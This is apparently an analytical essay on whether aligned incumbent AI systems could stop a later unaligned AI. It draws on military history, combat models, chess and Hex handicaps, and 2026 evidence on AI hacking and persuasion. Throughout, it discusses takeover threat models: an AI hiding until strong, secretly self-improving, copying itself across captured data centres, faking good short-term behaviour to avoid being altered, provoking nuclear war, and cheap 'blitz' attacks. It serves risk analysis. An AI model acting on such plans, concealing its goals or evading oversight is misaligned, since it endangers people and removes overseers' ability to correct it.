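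*Reversal of Fortune* (2002), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, seems to contradict this. They estimated how rich former European colonies had been in 1500 from their population density and the share of their people living in towns. The richer ones, such as Mexico, Peru and India, are now poorer than those that were thinly settled, such as Canada and Australia. They argued that where there were many people to exploit, Europeans set up institutions to extract wealth, and where there were few, Europeans settled in large numbers under laws that protected property. The gap widened in the nineteenth century, when countries with secure property rights were better able to industrialise.

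Much of the conflict disappears if one follows peoples instead of places, because the lead in technology lasted among people who moved. Australia is rich today largely because of people whose ancestors lived in Europe in 1500, and Comin and his colleagues found that past technology was more strongly linked to present income once they allowed for migration. The Aztecs had wealth that a conqueror could take over intact, including a system for collecting tribute, which the Spanish largely kept running. The incumbents would also hold many assets that work for whoever controls them, such as data centres and automated factories.

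### Pioneers and market leaders

Companies lose their leads more often than nations do. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) traced the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had found that the first company in a market tends to dominate it, but they had mostly surveyed companies that still existed. Golder and Tellis used historical records to include pioneers that had failed. They found that 47% of pioneers failed and that the average pioneer had about 10% of its market. The companies that led their markets early in the growth phase did much better in the long run, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

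Being first is therefore a weaker advantage than being large. The argument about incumbents depends on size, since it assumes that aligned AI is already in wide use. But the company that builds the first aligned AGI can't count on supplying the systems people use ten years later.

A large company may also stay in front by luck. John Sutton examined this possibility in a 2007 article on the persistence of market leadership, using data on Japanese industries. Suppose a leader has 30% of a market, its nearest rival has 20%, and neither company is better than the other. The gap between them changes randomly each year, typically by about two percentage points. After ten years, the random changes add up to about six points (two times the square root of ten), so the leader is still ahead about 94% of the time. If the gap typically changed by ten points a year, the leader would still be ahead only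 about 62% of the time.

A large lead can therefore last for years without any advantage in skill, but only in a stable market, which AI has not been. Incumbents with a million times a newcomer's resources would lead by far more than ten percentage points, but a new training method or weapon could shift the balance much more than it shifts in a typical year in Japanese manufacturing.

### Why some leads lasted

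Leads lasted longest when they made the next advance easier. Societies with many technologies learned new ones more easily, and no rival could steal the whole collection at once. The American nuclear monopoly depended on a few designs and one difficult industrial process, and it lasted four years. A lead in aligned AI resembles both cases. Incumbents that do research can use each generation to build the next, but someone could copy the weights of their best model onto a few disks.

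The way a society organised its power also mattered. Pizarro gained so much power by capturing the Inca emperor because the empire's orders came from him. A defence run from a single control centre would have the same weakness, since a later unaligned AI could take over the centre and control the rest. Spreading control among many governments and companies removes that target, but it gives the AI more factions to set against one another, as Cortés turned the Aztecs' subjects against them. Japan faced much stronger Western fleets in the 1850s and kept its independence partly because it learned foreign methods quickly. It had time to do so because the foreigners mostly wanted trade.

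That last condition applies to most of these cases. The losers were rarely exterminated, although European diseases and conquest killed a large part of the American population. Winners usually wanted labour, taxes or customers, so they had reasons to keep the defeated alive. The United States lost in Vietnam and remained the richest country in the world. A company that loses its market goes bankrupt, and its employees find other jobs. Leaders could therefore survive losing fairly often. Winning 70% or even 90% of the time was good enough, but it would not be if a single defeat meant that everybody died. An AI with robots to run its power stations might have no use for people, and so no such reason to keep them alive.

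The newcomers in these historical cases also seem stronger than an AI built by a careless group would be at first. The Soviet Union was already one of the two most powerful states when it built its bomb, and North Vietnam received weapons from the Soviet Union and China. Cortés defied his superiors, but his guns, his horses and many of his reinforcements came from Spanish territories, and his claim to speak for a great king helped him get an audience with the emperor. Arreguín-Toft found that the choice of strategy mattered just as much when the weaker side received no outside help, but those weaker sides were mostly states or large rebel movements with land, soldiers and popular support.

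A newcomer without a sponsor would have none of these, but it could copy itself. Cortés needed native warriors because 500 Spaniards couldn't garrison a country, and he couldn't turn captured Aztec weapons into more Spaniards. An AI that captured a data centre could run thousands more copies of itself there the same day, all pursuing the same goal, until someone cut the power.

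## Whether one smarter AI can defeat many weaker ones

The two sides in those wars differed in weapons, experience, allies and luck, so it is hard to tell how much of one advantage makes up for a lack of another. Tyre uses an example of two drone fleets in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* to isolate how many times more resources the less intelligent side needs for an even chance of winning. One could plot this ratio against the gap in intelligence. The more steeply the curve climbs, the more intelligence-dominant the contest.

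Premise 4, that a side with far greater resources defeats a smarter opponent, can hold even if intelligence counts for a lot. The incumbents only need a large enough lead in resources to offset the newcomer's greater intelligence. A lead of a million to one might be enough where ten to one is not. For most contests that matter, nobody knows how large a lead would offset a given gap in intelligence. Tyre asked, for example, which of two companies would make faster progress in AI research if one had an AI with an IQ of 150 and the other had an AI with an IQ of 130 but ten times the computing power. He also suspected that the lead needed to offset the same gap changes with the level of intelligence, so contests between people may be a poor guide to contests between much more capable machines.

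### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers trade against fighting quality during the First World War, with aerial combat in mind. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the incumbents have N units and the newcomer has n, where a unit might be a drone. Each incumbent unit destroys e enemy units per hour, and each newcomer unit destroys f. If every unit can see an enemy and fire at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing:

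dN/dt = −f·n and dn/dt = −e·N

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dn = f·n / (e·N), or e·N dN = f·n dn. Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

e·N² − f·n²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, N can never reach zero, so the incumbents win. Each side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law. A newcomer outnumbered ten to one needs units 10², or a hundred, times as effective to break even.

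Now suppose that both sides fire blindly into an area where they know the enemy to be. The chance of a hit also depends on how many targets the area contains, so

dN/dt = −f·n·N and dn/dt = −e·N·n

Dividing one loss rate by the other gives dN/dn = f/e, so e·N − f·n stays constant. Under this linear law, a newcomer outnumbered ten to one needs units only ten times as effective to match the larger side. The same law applies to a series of duels, because the larger side's spare units have to wait.

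*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient fighting with hand weapons and to modern bombardment, and the square law to direct fire. Biologists use the same distinction for animals that fight in groups. According to *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, individual ability may matter most in a series of duels, but numbers may count disproportionately when members of the larger group gang up on isolated opponents. If incumbents outnumbered a newcomer a million to one and could gang up in this way, the square law implies that the newcomer's units would have to be a trillion times as effective to match them.

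Many weaker AIs could lose much of their numerical advantage by fighting separately. In MacKay's example, a force outnumbered two to one but three times as effective loses if it meets the whole enemy at once. If it fights the enemy in two halves, one after the other, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left. A newcomer facing ten incumbents, each its own size, has to be a hundred times as effective if they attack together, but only ten times if it can fight them one by one. Hiding also helps the outnumbered side. MacKay notes that a force can disperse and disguise itself so that the enemy has to fire blindly, and that blind fire becomes less effective in proportion to the area it has to cover.

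A small but much more effective force may do well even in the open. MacKay considers a "target-rich environment", in which each unit of the small force always has something to shoot at but the large force can't use its full numbers. Suppose 1,000 incumbent units face ten newcomer units that are each a thousand times as effective. Under the square law, the incumbents win easily, with a strength of 1,000,000 against the newcomer's 100,000. In MacKay's modified model, the incumbents have only about seven units left when the newcomer has lost five of its ten.

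Neither law fits real battles well. Analysts have tried raising each side's numbers to whatever power best fits the records, where a power of 1 gives the linear law and 2 gives the square law. MacKay reports that the best fit varies enormously from battle to battle. One analysis of many battles that he cites implies a power of about 0.7, in which case a force outnumbered ten to one would need only about five times the effectiveness, so the incumbents shouldn't count on the square law. Both laws also assume that losses build up gradually, so they don't apply to weapons that kill everyone at once.

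### Handicaps in chess and Go

Lanchester's laws compare numbers with effectiveness, but Tyre asked about intelligence, and nobody knows how much a given gain in intelligence increases effectiveness. Board games come closer to an answer because players have measured ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above about a hundred times as much. Games in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece, show how much material offsets a given rating gap.

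An amateur chess player can beat a far stronger opponent if he has an extra queen. The blogger titotal, who rates himself at about 1100, tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish 14, an engine rated around 3549. His nominal chance of winning an even game was about one in 1.3 million. When the engine played without its queen, which gave him only 30% more material by the usual count, he won nine games out of ten by avoiding big mistakes and trading off pieces at every opportunity. He broke even when the engine played without both bishops, but needed about 50 games to win one when it played without a rook, because a rook does little until late in the game. He was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's chances against an AGI to an amateur's against a grandmaster and thought the details hardly mattered.

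Newer results are much worse for the weaker side. Stockfish chooses moves as though its opponent will always find the best reply, so it has little reason to set traps from a lost position. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play without some of their pieces. In November 2025 one of them played 31 games without a rook against players in Jerusalem, who were rated about 2170 on average. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and were competing for prize money, while the engine played at blitz speed on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Every human winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these engines, now estimates that under these time limits giving up a rook makes the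 game even against a player rated about 2400, and giving up a knight makes it even against one rated about 2600. If the engine's strength is around 3500, the rook is worth about 1,100 rating points and the knight about 900.

The engine is even stronger at blitz speed. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win more games than he lost against a version that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14. Online results probably overstate the engine's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to harder odds while those who lose keep playing, and that people copy the engine's fast pace. The match in Jerusalem is therefore better evidence.

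In chess, extra material is worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman, as titotal quotes him, thought a knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of master strength, perhaps 600 to a good club player, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Aligned AI systems that are nearly as capable as a newcomer should therefore gain far more from a lead in resources than people could alone. Thinking time also helped the human players. The engine without a rook performed about 600 points worse when its opponents had 90 minutes than when they had three minutes. Incumbents might benefit in the same way if they can slow a conflict down, for example by disconnecting a network while they work out what is happening.

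The evidence from Go is similar, though more informal. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Chinese program FineArt gives professionals a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 or 19 points, and wins about 90% of the games. That win rate means it is still almost 400 Elo points ahead after the handicap. If each further stone is worth 200 to 400 Elo points to players of that strength, they would need three or four stones in total to have even odds.

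### Strength and computing power in Hex

Chess handicaps measure material, but the resource that matters most for AI is computing power. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength in the board game Hex depends on it. Jones trained about 200 models through self-play, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells, and then had them play one another. Between beginner level and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. A model trained with a hundredth of its opponent's compute would win about one game in 300.

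Paul Christiano suggested a toy model that behaves much the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Jones speculated that playing Hex may amount to searching a pool of strategies whose size depends on computing power, but he stressed that the resemblance to the toy model might be a coincidence. If real conflicts worked like the toy model, a newcomer with 1% of the resources would win 1% of the time, as in the strategy-stealing argument.

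He also found that a player can make up for weaker training by thinking longer. For every tenfold increase in training, a model needed about a fifteenth of the computing power during play to reach the same strength. This answers Tyre's question directly for Hex, at least within the range Jones tested. If the newcomer's model took ten times as much training, the incumbents can match it by using about 15 times as much computing power on each move. They would presumably have enough if they outnumbered the newcomer by a thousand to one.

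The same relation may hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. But Hex on a 9×9 board has a ceiling, since a model trained for about three hours on one 2018 graphics card plays it almost perfectly. A government with far more computing power would have almost no advantage over a hobbyist with that card. Jones saw no sudden jumps in strength below the ceiling, though he thought this might be peculiar to such a simple game.

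### What games leave out

Both players in chess know the rules and see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece. The real world allows secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal thought would favour the more intelligent side. But a real lead in resources could be far larger than an extra queen, and a new AI might depend on its enemies for electricity. He added that intelligence would do little to stop a missile already heading for the AI's servers. A reader replied that this assumes somebody has noticed the new AI, and that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak.

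Games also measure skill at a single task. *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* tested over 6,000 chess players in a "beauty contest", a type of game in which players typically try to guess a number close to some fraction of the average guess. Grandmasters' skill at chess did not carry over to this game. They chose much as other people do, even against opponents of their own strength. An AI's abilities may be just as uneven, so it's misleading to ask whether a newcomer is smarter than the incumbents in general. A newcomer that is mediocre at most things could still be the world's best at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids.

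Games also don't settle whether many weaker minds add up to a stronger one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves over the internet. Voting is a poor way to find a brilliant move if most voters can't recognise it. Christiano's toy model suggests that numbers help only if the group can spot the best of its ideas. This is easy for some tasks, such as attacking software, where anyone can run the program to see whether a proposed attack works. Choosing the best of a million plans for keeping an alliance together would be much harder, and a newcomer with better judgment might have more of an advantage there.

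### Superior intelligence or superior numbers

In Tyre's terms, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the curve goes straight up once the intelligence gap is wide enough, because a sufficiently intelligent system could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. If so, extra queens wouldn't help against a player who can make moves the opponent doesn't know exist, just as extra soldiers wouldn't protect anyone from a gas that nobody can detect.

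That argument shows only that some contests might be like this. As titotal objected, the same reasoning would "prove" that Stockfish could find the perfect plan to beat him without its queen, which it failed to do. Later engines did learn to win many such games, at least in fast play, against better players than titotal. But no engine can win with only a king, however intelligent it is, because the rules make that impossible. The disagreement is therefore about whether physics and biology allow a small, isolated system to win. Yudkowsky's example is microscopic weapons, but nobody has built one, so the evidence is mostly theoretical.

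Holden Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that AI could defeat humanity even if no AI were much cleverer than a talented person, because "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". In his scenario, several hundred million AI copies would equal around 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could pay for more copies by trading or writing software. He compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet.

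If numbers and resources decide the outcome, a late newcomer is at a disadvantage, because the incumbents have most of both. Someone who fears AI for Karnofsky's reasons should therefore be less worried about a rogue system that starts on sixteen chips, provided the incumbents are aligned and can work together. Karnofsky thought the situation might be more dangerous if people had built few AIs, since a single rogue could then copy itself with little competition for computers. Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* is consistent with this view, since it describes the most likely catastrophe as many widely used systems failing together, not a single system outwitting everybody.

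However, Karnofsky's argument supports the incumbents less than it seems to. He showed that a large number of AIs could win without superior intelligence, but this leaves open whether a much smarter AI could win while outnumbered. If both are possible, we should expect the incumbents to defeat any newcomer of similar ability, but they could lose to one that was much more capable.

### Limits on what intelligence can do

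The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argued that extra intelligence helps much less in some fields than in others. They distinguished AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from AIs that plan over years. People can judge a bridge design before it is built, but they can judge a strategy for a country only after living with the results. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks, but they doubted that a long-term AI would have a large advantage over people who use short-term AIs, which is the relevant comparison. Their example was a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI.

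Their main reason was chaos. Small differences in today's weather grow over time, so a better model improves tomorrow's forecast a lot and next year's hardly at all. If wars and economies behave similarly, a plan with dozens of steps fails for reasons no intelligence could foresee. They also pointed to test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argued that if leading a large organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

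The Swedish figures seem to be weak evidence about AI. The people in them differ by one or two standard deviations, and a new AI might differ from its opponents by far more. Boards may also choose leaders for their connections or because staff trust them, reasons that have little to do with the value of planning. The argument from chaos is better, but it applies to long plans, and an attacker can prefer short ones. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking and developing technology, both of which are useful for attacking people. One reader of their essay remarked that an AI needs to find only one plan that gives it a significant advantage.

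A smarter AI is also limited by the need to experiment. A chess engine can try a move, take it back and try another millions of times, but nobody can undo a failed coup. Barak and Edelman pointed out that this makes long-term strategy hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of ending in failure, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps, so a learner rarely sees a success. Developers have since come to rely heavily on trial and error to train their best language models, so training has turned out to be less of an obstacle than Barak and Edelman suggested. But an attacker still has to test a new weapon. Growing cells and building factories takes time, and running experiments makes a newcomer easier to notice. An attacker could skip the experiments where it can simulate the physics accurately, which is one reason to expect software to be more vulnerable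 than armies.

Barak and Edelman hoped that people could use short-term AIs to prove important software secure, which would keep out even a clever attacker. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where *AI will change the world but won't take it over* also appeared, objected that an AI might pick up a long-term goal during training and perform well on its short-term tasks so that nobody would alter it. If so, the AIs used to prove the software secure might not be short-term AIs. Premise 1 could fail in this way too, and the argument about resources doesn't address the problem.

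### Why a late newcomer would be smarter

This question matters only if the newer AI is smarter than the existing ones, and a late, cheaply built system normally wouldn't be. It could still overtake them in three main ways.

A newcomer's builders might find a much better algorithm, but a newcomer with a thousandth of the incumbents' computing power would need one a thousand times as efficient just to match them. Even at the pace at which image classifiers became cheaper to train, partly thanks to better chips, a thousandfold gain takes more than five years, and the newcomer would have to make it alone and in secret while the incumbents made none. Such a gain is unlikely in general ability but much easier in a narrow field that others have neglected. The volunteers who taught Leela to play chess without a rook started from a strong, free engine and ran it on home computers. By late 2025 their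 best network for rook odds was a year old, yet the engine had improved rapidly because they had changed how it searched for moves. A newcomer might similarly take a published model and make it the world's best at something that nobody had thought to defend against.

An AI might also improve itself rapidly in secret, as in Seth Herd's scenario, where somebody tells an AGI to hide and improve itself. If each improvement made the next one easier, a small head start with the right method could become a large lead before anyone noticed. Barak and Edelman doubted that an AI could do this by rewriting its code without more hardware. If ability depends mainly on data and computing power, an AI would need more of them to improve, and buying or stealing many chips is hard to hide. The results in Hex fit this view, since each further 500 points took ten times as much computing power as the last. But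 those results come from one training method, and an AI that invented a better one could gain strength without more computing power.

The incumbents could also improve themselves, and they would have far more copies to do the research. A secret project would overtake them only if it found something they had missed, or if extra copies added little to research, perhaps because each idea depended on the one before. In that case, the incumbents' numbers would help them less in AI research than in most other contests.

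The remaining way requires no discovery. The incumbents might choose to stay below some level of ability because they can't yet align a more capable system, or because governments have agreed on a limit. A newcomer whose builders ignored the limit could then become the smartest AI in the world, especially if it started from stolen weights and chips had become cheap. The incumbents would know how to build something as capable and could lift the limit once they discovered the newcomer. But training a large model takes weeks or months, and until it was ready they would have to defend themselves with the systems they already had.

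## Cheap attacks that go round the defences

A newcomer could do terrible damage without being smarter than the incumbents. If an attack takes few resources to carry out and a great many to stop, a fairly ordinary AI could use it, and so could a person with an obedient AI. Premise 5 is that no such attack gets round the incumbents' defences. New evidence on this appeared in 2026, though nearly all of it concerns hacking and persuasion.

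### The attacker's choice

Attackers choose where to fight. Suppose the incumbents have secured power grids, banks and armies, but usually notice a new disease only after thousands of people have caught it. A newcomer then has no reason to attack the grid when it could use a disease instead. Tyre called this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy cover tend to be the most likely to claim. Defenders face the attacks they are worst at stopping, rather than a fair sample of the possible ones.

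In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin present a "single domain theorem", which is that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They otherwise favour defence in layers, so that one layer catches what another misses. If three layers each stop 80% of attacks, independently of one another, only 0.2^3, or 0.8%, get through all three. But layers help only against the kinds of attack they cover, so disease surveillance and vaccines do nothing about a forged missile warning.

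If there are twenty routes to catastrophe, and the incumbents have an independent 95% chance of blocking each one, their chance of blocking all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Making one route perfectly safe raises this only to about 38%. To have a 95% chance of blocking all twenty, they would need about a 99.7% chance of blocking each one.

These figures apply to an attacker who can try every route or tell beforehand which ones are open. An attacker who gets one attempt and must choose a route blindly has only a 5% chance of success. Much of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from being able to look for gaps without getting caught. That is easy with published software, which anyone can examine on their own computers, but hard with a government's response to an epidemic. The routes may not be independent either. If a single factor, such as how competent governments are, decided whether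 the defences held on every route, the incumbents would have a 95% chance of withstanding the attacker.

The result depends most on the number of domains, and twenty is only an illustration. Barten and Martin require each domain to be sufficient for takeover, a strict condition that perhaps only two meet. If so, the incumbents would hold both about 90% of the time. The theorem is close to true by definition, so the disagreement is about how many domains would each be enough for takeover.

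### Many newcomers

Small risks also add up over time. If each of a hundred newcomers had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of survival would be only about 37%. For survival to remain likely in the long run, the risk per newcomer has to fall faster than the number of newcomers grows.

Suppose ten newcomers appear in the first year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk for that year is about 1%. If the number of newcomers grows by 10% a year and the risk from each shrinks at the same pace, the yearly risk stays at 1%, and the chance of surviving a century is again 37%. If the risk from each newcomer falls by 20% a year instead, the yearly risk shrinks by 12% a year, and the total over all future years is only about 8%.

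The risk could fall if the incumbents learn from each failed attack, or jump if, for example, someone publishes a method that every later newcomer can use. Newcomers' chances of success are also correlated. If the first hundred fail because the defences are good, the next one will probably fail too, so a long record of failures is some evidence of safety, though weaker evidence if newcomers' abilities are growing quickly.

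### Hacking

Hacking is the route with the firmest evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the longest hacking task that AI models can complete 80% of the time without help, based on estimates of how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Its November estimate had been a doubling every eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

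Defenders had hoped for a head start when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that this head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two runs out of ten, and Mythos Preview had completed it in three. No earlier model had completed it.

AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security than the earlier networks, and nobody planted a way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would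 solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI responded to the intruder. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A network configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break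 into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Paying one engineer for the five months it took to build the network would cost well over a hundred times the smaller figure. But this comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because a company secures its network once and every attacker has to pay separately. The company could also run the same model against its own network for the same $168 and find the gap first. Fixing the gaps costs the defender more, because it has to close every one on every machine, including a hospital's twenty-year-old scanner, while the attacker needs only one. Haigh advised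 organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

Any newcomer would probably get such abilities months after the incumbents, so the danger depends on how many networks are still vulnerable by then. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, which suggests that defenders may not get a gradual warning.

Hackers have already used AI in separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to the Jakarta Post. Engadget reported that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days. The attacks did harm, but all three governments continued to function. A newcomer would probably find hacking most useful for stealing money and computing power, or for opening one of the other routes.

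### Engineered disease

Engineered disease could kill far more people than hacking, but there is much less evidence about it. The Covid-19 pandemic, which gives some idea of the harm to defenders, killed at least seven million people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars, even though the first vaccines were ready within a year. Nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend to cause something worse, but even a hundred million dollars, far more than most criminals could afford, would be tiny compared with the damage.

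The best-known attempt by a private group to commit mass murder with such weapons failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. According to *AI and cheap weapons*, the cult grew a vaccine strain of anthrax in the vain hope that it would be lethal, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway was too impure to kill on a large scale. The paper attributes these failures to the cult's poor understanding of the weapons, not a lack of resources, and argues that a powerful enough AI could supply the missing expertise.

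This is plausible, but one failed cult can't show how much expertise alone would have changed. Practical skill, secrecy and the loyalty of the people involved may be just as hard to get. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers and hacking as moderately favouring them, in a table they call speculative. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. A disease would have to reach remote islands and isolated farms, and some people would survive infection. An attack that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people alive.

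Defenders against biological attacks can use some protections without knowing which disease is coming. But an attacker can keep its preparations small and hidden until it is ready, so defenders may have to protect billions of people against something made in one laboratory.

### Provoked wars and cheap drones

An unaligned AI without weapons could try to get someone else to use theirs. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd described nuclear weapons as "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". There are about 12,000 warheads, and the AI would only need to make one government believe that another has attacked it or is about to.

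False alarms have happened without AI. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Interceptor fighters and the president's airborne command post took off before officers, who found nothing on satellites or radar, recognised the alarm as false. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

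These incidents show that false signals can reach the people who advise on a launch, and that independent checks and sceptical officers have so far caught them. A newcomer would have to fool several systems at once, probably during a crisis, when officers are more likely to believe an attack is real. Independent warning systems cost billions of dollars, but governments have them anyway. Estimates of how likely a deliberate deception is to succeed are largely guesswork.

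Drones have much clearer prices. The Iranian-designed long-range drones that Russia has fired at Ukraine cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, while an American Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, around a hundred times as much. This is the usual example of a cheap attack against a costly defence, though a defender may still gain by spending $4 million to save a power station worth a hundred times that. Running out of missiles is a worse problem, so Ukraine has turned to guns, jamming and small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

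Ukraine's attack on 1 June 2025 resembles what a later unaligned AI might do. Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia, and launched them at its bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and American officials estimated about half as many. The drones cost a tiny fraction of what they destroyed, and Russia didn't stop them even though it has one of the world's largest air-defence systems. But Ukraine had a state's intelligence service and agents who could drive lorries, and an AI would first have to recruit people like these.

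Evidence from Ukraine is therefore useful for estimating what it costs to attack a particular target, but it is weak evidence about whether drones could bring down a civilisation. A later unaligned AI might achieve more with a few drones by making it look as if one nuclear power had used them against another.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is unusually careful because people with strong incentives competed directly with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid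 research and could win £1,000. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, but their results didn't significantly improve. They did as well as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally, the AI replied with almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI seems to have won largely by making more factual claims, about 37 in each conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Whether the claims were true made little difference to how persuasive they were, and the participants mostly couldn't tell which were true.

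In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23, while an AI can hold the same conversation for pennies.

But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy conversation, which few people would do with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also pointed out that in mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can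 matter more than how persuasive it is.

That last point favours the incumbents, who would own most of the channels and have persuasive AI of their own. The experiments didn't have AIs argue against each other, which is the contest that would matter here. Persuasion looks like a slow and visible way to turn whole populations against aligned AI, and the other side would have the chance to reply.

Persuasion that soon fades can still work on one person at the right moment. A technician who connects a machine to the internet or an official who approves a payment has to be convinced for only five minutes. Defenders would have to protect everyone with that kind of access, all the time. The experiments are weak evidence of how well this would work, because giving away part of £1 is much easier than breaking a rule when you could lose your job for it.

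### Ruin without victory

A newcomer might want to control the world or only to destroy it, and most attacks that need few resources are much better suited to destruction. An AI that wants to last needs electricity, replacement chips and people to repair things. A plague or a nuclear war would take these away, and the AI's computers would stop soon after the power stations did. Until robots can do this work, the deadliest attacks would be suicidal for such an AI. It would have to rely on hacking, persuasion and patient trading, where the incumbents' greater resources help them most.

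This protection weakens as industry becomes automated. If the incumbents run power stations and chip factories without human workers, a newcomer no longer needs people to supply it with electricity and chips. But killing people with a plague wouldn't give it control of them. The incumbents' AIs would still run the power stations and factories and oppose the newcomer, unless those AIs stopped working once there was no one left to serve. So a newcomer that killed everyone might still lose.

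Barten and Martin's "blitz" scenario falls between causing destruction and taking control. A later unaligned AI that isn't ready for a takeover attacks anyway, using several methods at once that each need few resources. It aims to create room to survive through chaos and extortion, and then tries to gather resources. Even if it failed completely, the attack could kill millions.

A newcomer that doesn't mind dying, perhaps because it obeys a person who wants everyone dead, can use every route of attack. Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that such people exist and sometimes have money and followers. Premise 5 is hardest to defend when the attackers are like this. Even if the incumbents are right that no newcomer will ever rule the world, they could be wrong that the world is safe from newcomers.

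### Whether the balance ever shifts for long

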